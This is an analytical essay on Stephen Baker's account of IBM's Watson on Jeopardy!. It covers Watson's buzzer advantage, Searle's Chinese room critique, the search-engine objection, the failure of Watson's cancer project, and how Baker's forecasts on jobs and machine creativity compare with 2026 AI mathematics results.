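Baker mostly compares Watson with people by how each reaches an answer. The article adapted from the book describes Ferrucci's picture of the human approach, in which a person sends a sum such as 36 plus 43 to the part of the brain that does arithmetic and a literature question to another part. Ferrucci didn't investigate whether brains really work this way. He concluded only that people know where to start and a machine would not, so Blue J started everywhere at once.

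Another IBM project did begin with the brain. At IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, Dharmendra Modha was building a simulation with 700 million electronic neurons. He hoped to map a cat's brain, then a monkey's and eventually a human's. Ferrucci thought this work might one day produce machines that think more like people, but he needed a working Jeopardy! player within two years. Baker concluded that if Blue J succeeded, it would be a triumph of engineering more than of science.

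Watson also differed from people in when it could buzz. People have an idea of what they know, as Baker put it in the Nova post, and can buzz expecting an answer that hasn't yet come to mind. Watson could buzz only once it had an answer and a confidence figure for it.

Baker described the human technique in more detail to Roell. "No one listens to Alex Trebek," he said. The players speed-read the clue on the screen, looking for keywords to judge whether they are likely to know the answer. If so, they try to win the buzz and then use the four or five seconds they have left to come up with the answer. Viewers could see Jennings win the buzz and then struggle for the response. The Goodreads review quotes one player in the book who described the thumb pressing the buzzer "while the brain races to catch up".

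Watson took longer than the human players to be ready, but it pressed the button much faster. A light tells players when they may buzz, and Watson reacted to it in about a hundredth of a second. The best humans compensated by anticipating the end of Trebek's sentence, which Baker compared to a jazz musician sensing the next beat. A player who buzzes too early is locked out for a quarter of a second, which never happened to Watson because it waited for the light. According to Baker, Jeopardy! made IBM build a mechanical finger so that Watson had to press a real button.

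Watson's advantage on the buzzer makes its victory weaker evidence of understanding. Jennings wrote in Slate that among humans the fastest thumb wins more games than the fastest brain, and that a machine-driven thumb makes the advantage larger. Watson's accuracy is therefore a better guide than its winnings to how well it handled language.

Baker's contrast between sensing and finding an answer holds for ordinary clues but not for Watson's bets. To place them, Watson estimated its accuracy in advance, which was a crude version of the human sense of knowing. The estimate applied to a whole category, while a person can have that sense about a single clue.

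### Where the two were alike

Baker also found a mistake that people and Watson share. During the interview he asked Roell how many of each type of animal Moses brought onto the ark, and she said two. The right answer is none, because the ark was Noah's. The question came from *The User Illusion*, Tor Nørretranders's book about how little information reaches the conscious mind and how much of the rest people fill in from expectation. Roell focused on the important part of the question, the number of animals, and missed the wrong name. Baker said Watson falls for such tricks too, because "animals", "ark" and a biblical figure all point to two.

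Baker didn't say whether anyone had asked Watson this question, but his prediction fits how Watson's scoring worked. Even if Watson gave the same answer as a person, the person would see the mistake at once on hearing the name Noah. In Watson, the mismatched name would have been only one weak piece of evidence among many strong ones, and nothing in Baker's account suggests that it could have gone back and detected that the question itself was faulty.

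Watson's doubt is a more flattering similarity to the human mind. Baker told Cook that Watson's constant uncertainty was "a smart approach" for a machine operating in human language. People need to doubt too, because ordinary sentences are ambiguous and a listener who commits to the first interpretation will often be wrong. Unlike a human listener, though, Watson couldn't ask what the speaker meant and could only weigh several possibilities.

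Baker gave Cook two explanations for the likenesses. He first said that the IBM team had paid little attention to the brain and that any parallels were superficial and due to chance. He then said that he found lots of parallels, and that they arose because people and Watson were tackling similar problems, not because they shared a design. The second explanation is better. A person or machine that has to answer an ambiguous clue in a few seconds will do well to concentrate on the most informative words and keep some doubt about the reading. This also explains the Moses mistake, which results from concentrating on those words.

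Jennings went further in his article. He recalls that IBM's programmers briefed him before the match, and that Watson's techniques "sounded just like mine". Watson picked out keywords, searched its memory for clusters of associations, and checked the best results against the category, the kind of answer wanted, and any hints about time, place and gender. It buzzed when its confidence score was high enough. A human player does this instantly and intuitively, but Jennings was convinced that his brain was doing "more or less the same thing". An IBM engineer told him afterwards that there was a lot of him in Watson.

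Jennings's testimony has some weight because few people have had more practice at the task, but he was inferring the steps rather than observing them, as his use of the word "intuitive" indicates. The blog post *Ken Jennings's Algorithms* (2011) objects that some IBM engineers had a pretty good idea of what went on inside Watson, while nobody could give a very good account of what goes on inside a brain. The engineer's compliment doesn't settle the question either, because the team had studied Jennings's games and style of play, which reveal little about how he remembers. The solid part of the comparison is Baker's explanation that the same problem calls for the same broad steps, though these can run on very different machinery. By Baker's own account of the buzzer, the steps don't always come in the same order.

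### Searle, Mitchell and IBM's reply

The philosopher John Searle denied that Watson understood anything in a February 2011 Wall Street Journal article, *Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'*. The blog post *Just FYI* quotes its main argument, which applies Searle's Chinese room to Watson. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the instructions and passes back other symbols, which are good answers. Searle argues that even if he became so skilled that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

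The boxes correspond to a computer's database, the book to its program and Searle to the computer. A computer has only the symbols and rules that Searle has in the room, and as he put it, "Symbols are not meanings." If he doesn't come to understand Chinese by following the program, no computer does either.

Searle's claim resembles Baker's passage on Othello but is much stronger. Baker argued from what Watson got wrong or couldn't do, so a machine that handled the wainscoting clue and the freezing water would have weakened his case. Searle assumes perfect performance from the start. In a 1999 summary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the program even enables the person in the room to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Baker said before the match that Watson couldn't pass for a human even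 at Jeopardy!, but this shortcoming would not affect Searle's argument.

The best-known objection to Searle's argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the book and the boxes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorize the book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. People who disagree about whether that reply succeeds will also disagree about whether Watson understands anything, and no quiz show result can settle the question. Baker made a milder statement to Cook, that humans understand what they say and write "far better" than Watson. This suggests a difference of degree, which Searle's argument rules out.

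Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, told Keany in *#3* that even a scaled-up Watson "wouldn't be humanlike in its intelligence". Her point is narrower than Searle's because it leaves open what a machine of a different design could do. Keany, a former Jeopardy! champion, adds that better algorithms might help a computer detect humor, but it still wouldn't get the joke. Baker's account of puns supports this. More processors and documents would have helped Watson find awkward words and set them aside, but wouldn't have brought it closer to seeing why they were funny.

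Ferrucci replied in the same article that his goal had been "to simply solve a task". Baker had expected a similar response. In the interview before the match, he mentioned researchers who believe that the secrets of intelligence lie in the brain and that machines like Watson merely simulate it. He didn't think IBM's scientists would dispute this, but he expected them to point out that even if the thinking was simulated, the answers were "the real thing".

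The reply is strong where only the answer matters. A help desk technician can use a correct solution without knowing whether the machine understood it. But the technician also needs to know which questions the machine is likely to get wrong, and that depends partly on what it failed to understand. Watson's confidence figure gave some warning, though it might well have been high on a trick question like the one about Moses, where nearly all the evidence points to the same wrong answer.

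## Where did Baker stand between enthusiasm and scepticism, and how have his judgements held up?

Baker admired Watson even though he denied that it grasped meaning. He compares it to a parrot in a newspaper article that also calls it "a dramatic advance in artificial intelligence". That month he told Cook that the improvement was "incremental, not a breakthrough", and he told Roell that Watson was "a blithering idiot" at almost everything except answering certain types of question.

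Baker used "dramatic" and "incremental" to judge different things. With Cook he was describing how well Watson handled tricky English, which he credited to years of steady progress in training machines on huge collections of data. In the newspaper he was judging the whole machine, in which many small improvements had added up to a large one. Baker reminded Planet MySQL that four years earlier IBM's system, then among the best, had got about one in three much plainer questions right. There he called Watson a huge advance in question answering, which is more accurate than "in artificial intelligence" because it names the one field where the advance took place.

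Baker saw "the extreme pragmatism of the approach" as new. Researchers had long quarrelled over whether machines should follow rules or learn from statistics. Watson's designers used both and judged them by results, so Baker called Watson "a product of agnostics". This fits his view that Watson was a triumph of engineering more than of science, and Ferrucci's recollections support him. On a podcast by Aventine, Ferrucci describes researchers who thought in terms of writing individual algorithms and publishing papers on them, while he cared only whether the complete system was getting better at the game. He recalls telling them they were already late when they said there was plenty of time.

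### Was Watson only a search engine?

Sceptics accepted that Watson had won but doubted it was much of an advance. The day after the last game aired, The New Atlantis described it as "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing added. The author thought most clues contained keywords so specific that a Google search for them would return the response on the first page of results. A program would then need only a little language processing to extract candidate responses, some statistical training to weigh them, and a few tricks for the odder categories.

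The evidence came from Stephen Wolfram, whose website Wolfram|Alpha computes answers from curated data. In *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, Wolfram (2011) describes how his team ran a random sample of the roughly 200,000 clues that had aired through several search engines, excluding websites about the show. According to Fox News, the correct response appeared on Google's first page of results for 69 percent of the clues, and in the top document for 66 percent. The first-page figure was 68 percent for Ask.com, 63 percent for Bing and 23 percent for Wikipedia's own search.

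These are high numbers for such a crude method. Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson makes it official* compared Google's 66 percent with the 60 percent of clues that an average contestant answers correctly and Jennings's 79 percent. The comparison is misleading, because a contestant has to produce the response, while the search engine only has to return a page that contains it among hundreds of other words. Wolfram acknowledged this himself. When his team simply took the title of the first result as the answer, it was right only about 20 percent of the time. A program that buzzed on every clue with that accuracy would lose an average of 60 cents for each dollar at stake.

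Baker made the same objection in *Founder compares his Wolfram-Alpha to Watson*, pointing out that a person using a search engine finds the answer in the document and judges how far to trust it, whereas Watson had to do both by itself. He added that IBM had run the same experiment and found answers for only 20 to 25 percent of clues. He didn't explain why this was so far below Wolfram's two-thirds, and he wrongly thought Wolfram had used all 200,000 clues. IBM's figure is close to Wolfram's result for page titles and to the result James Fan's homemade program got with a similar trick, so IBM was probably counting answers that a program could extract.

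Baker was right that the task was hard. He told Roell that "just looking up facts", as critics described Watson's work, was very difficult in itself, and that Watson did it only well enough to win a game show. The New Atlantis writer, replying to readers, agreed that Watson was "quite an accomplishment" but maintained that it applied existing methods to a new subject, and that the best idea had been to put a computer on Jeopardy! at all. This is close to Baker's own verdict about engineering.

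A language researcher took a similar position on the day of the first broadcast. Language Log's *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day* calls the choice of game "the true stroke of genius", because anyone can understand who won, whereas only experts can follow the usual tests of question-answering systems. But the post also credits IBM with real technical advances that the search engine comparison leaves out. Most language software of the time just gave its best guess, while Watson had to judge whether the guess was good enough. Watson also analyzed text more deeply than a keyword search does, and still answered in a second or two.

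Wolfram's deeper criticism was that Watson only matched questions to text statistically. His own system converted a question into a precise form and computed the answer, so "in a sense" it fully understood every answer it gave. The difference is real, but the precise approach was much worse at this task, which Wolfram said he hadn't built his system for. The second game's Final Jeopardy clue asked for the author whose most famous novel was inspired by a book about Wallachia and Moldavia, and Watson correctly answered Bram Stoker. When one of Wolfram's readers reworded the clue and typed it into Wolfram|Alpha, the site returned information about the profession of author.

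### The enthusiasts, and Baker's dependence on IBM

Before the match, Scientific American reported that computer scientists considered Watson an important advance that would lead to much better search engines and help scientists keep up with their fields. Kirkus Reviews went further, writing that Baker's book "finds us at the dawn of a singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change the world beyond prediction. The New Atlantis responded to such talk by saying that if the Singularity had just happened on Jeopardy!, it was "damned underwhelming". According to Language Log, IBM was happy to encourage the idea of a new age, although Ferrucci responsibly said that Watson was only one step towards machines that truly understand language.

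Baker's view was closer to Ferrucci's than to Kirkus's. He told Cook that AI would fall short of human communication and thought for "a long while", and that Watson and similar machines were "just powerful tools". The subtitle of the paperback edition sold by the bookshop Tattered Cover, *The Story of Watson, the Computer That Will Transform Our World*, makes a bolder claim for that one machine than anything in Baker's interviews supports.

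Maclean's called the book "effectively a tie-in", and the book's timetable gives the charge some support. Baker heard about Watson over lunch at IBM, signed his contract in January 2010, and had a partial e-book on sale exactly a year later, about three weeks before the broadcast. He needed IBM's permission to watch Watson being developed, and the match to give his story an ending. He also wrote for IBM's Smarter Planet blog shortly before the match, which a more distant reporter might have avoided.

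But Baker told Planet MySQL that IBM never asked to approve what he wrote. The producers of Jeopardy! were more anxious, and he had to send them a long list of the book's facts about the show. He didn't hide Watson's failures. Maclean's itself retells how the machine developed a speech defect and answered "What is Pakistand?" A Bloomberg News review in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2011) adds that his last chapter covers judgment calls and equipment malfunctions that viewers never saw.

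The access IBM gave Baker probably affected how he told the story more than what he concluded about the machine. He described the book as "a little closer to sports" than to a corporate drama. The suspense comes from whether IBM's team can turn a dumb machine into a champion, so readers naturally end up hoping the team will succeed. But winning at Jeopardy! was a poor test of whether IBM could sell the technology, and Baker had little evidence on that question beyond the company's hopes.

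### Jobs, medicine and "a year or two"

Baker expected machines like Watson to displace people who answer questions for a living, "probably starting with telephone call centers". He told Cook that Watson would most likely be used first on technology help desks. But one of IBM's early customers was the health insurer WellPoint, which, according to Discover, hired Watson in September 2011 to help doctors make diagnoses and suggest treatments.

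Baker's guess was better as a forecast of which workers would feel the effects early, though it took more than a decade to come true. The payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service employees, according to an essay by Bright Simons excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Don't eat your seed corn*. That figure is Klarna's estimate of its own product. Simons also reports that the language-learning company Duolingo cut a tenth of its contractors to make room for AI, so the effects were not confined to call centres.

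On medicine and law, Baker mostly reported IBM's hopes. The company had signed an early deal with Nuance and Columbia University Medical Center, and doctors might one day use the machine to suggest diagnoses or identify dangerous drug combinations. IBM also imagined using Watson as a paralegal to search for precedents. Baker gave no date for the legal work, so that forecast is too vague to judge.

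The medical plans went badly. Gorski (2017), in *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, recalls that five years earlier IBM had promised to revolutionize cancer treatment. Watson would process the thousands of oncology studies published every year, along with patient records and expert advice, and recommend a treatment. Writing a week after a STAT News report, Gorski concluded that IBM's "hubris and hype" had crashed into reality.

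In *LLM hype brings memories of IBM Watson*, Reiter describes visiting the Watson team several times and sitting through commercial presentations that promised to change everything but included few success stories. Almost all the presentations mentioned the cancer project, which failed. At one for the oil and gas industry, a man from a major energy company said it was all very impressive but he didn't understand how Watson could help him run his oil platforms and refineries, and nobody from IBM responded.

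Reiter quotes Strickland's IEEE Spectrum article, which blames a "fundamental mismatch" between how machines learn and how doctors work. Watson's training shows part of this mismatch. For Jeopardy!, the software used thousands of old clues with known responses to learn which evidence was reliable. Cancer cases don't come with such clear answers, because each patient receives one course of treatment and nobody finds out what the others would have done. Baker didn't raise this difficulty with Cook or Roell, although he knew how much Watson depended on old clues.

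Baker told Planet MySQL that machines able to read millions of documents and score their answers would disrupt several industries, but that it was "still open to question" whether IBM or a competitor would supply them. Reiter notes that IBM now uses the name Watson as a general label for its AI products and no longer for the system that played Jeopardy!. In June 2026, for example, IBM (2026) announced "watsonx" features for the Wimbledon tennis app. The subheading of an Atlantic article by Schwerin (2023), *America Forgot About IBM Watson. Is ChatGPT Next?*, says the champion was "sanded down into business tools".

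Other companies have since come much closer to the machine diagnostician that IBM had in mind. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of complex simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for doctors who could consult references, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Microsoft is still preparing a study of how the system performs alongside clinicians in a Boston hospital.

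Baker's most aggressive forecast was that "within a year or two" machines like Watson would be much smarter, faster and more clever with words, and would be "crashing into the workplace". It appears in Microsoft's unsigned summary of a talk he gave there, so the wording may not be his. The forecast was about a decade too early. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* recounts that late in 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus was still explaining why voice assistants had "virtually no ability to converse". OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly afterwards.

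### "For many decades to come"

Baker also expected progress to be too slow on the question that mattered most to him. He told Roell that Watson couldn't come up with original ideas, carry on a conversation, create theory or understand causal relationships, and that people could remain masters of all these "for many decades to come". In a newspaper article five days earlier, he had been more careful, describing fresh ideas as uniquely human "at least for now".

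Machines managed conversation first, when ChatGPT appeared less than twelve years later. Original ideas took somewhat longer. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems working autonomously had made significant contributions to research mathematics. One was on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

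On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

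The results went well beyond one company's release. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved perhaps the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis.

Baker's forecast could be defended on the grounds that solving a problem doesn't always take an original idea. A machine might find a counterexample by trying enough cases, for instance, but only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. Specialists who recognized the methods were also impressed by them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found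 it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) likewise writes of the "clever new ideas" in the papers.

Sauer's example also shows how hard it is to separate originality from reuse. The model applied an existing trick where nobody had thought to use it, which Sauer says is how mathematicians often work.

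Open problems in mathematics are unusual research, though, because people have already chosen a precise question and a proof either works or doesn't. Baker's forecast has failed for conversation and for original ideas in mathematics, but the manuscripts are weaker evidence that it has failed for creating theory, which involves choosing the questions as well as answering them. Causal reasoning is harder to judge. Microsoft's system had to ask questions and order tests to work out what was wrong with a patient, which looks like reasoning from effects to causes, but a high score doesn't show how the system reached its diagnoses.

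The failed forecast also weakens Baker's career advice. He told Cook that people would increasingly need to come up with original ideas, and that machines were likely to displace those who couldn't. But research mathematicians' work depends on original ideas, and one of them, Tim Santens, wrote after OpenAI's release that their discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation".

Baker was still right that Watson couldn't hold a conversation or devise a proof; the systems of 2026 are quite different machines. His mistake was to treat one machine's weaknesses as what he called "a road map of where the greatest potential is for us". He had reason to be more careful. He notes in an article adapted from the book that the team had to use existing technology, and that a new kind of computer might one day come up with its own ideas. If Watson was an engineering feat achieved with the tools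 of 2007, its limits were poor evidence of what people would build with later tools.
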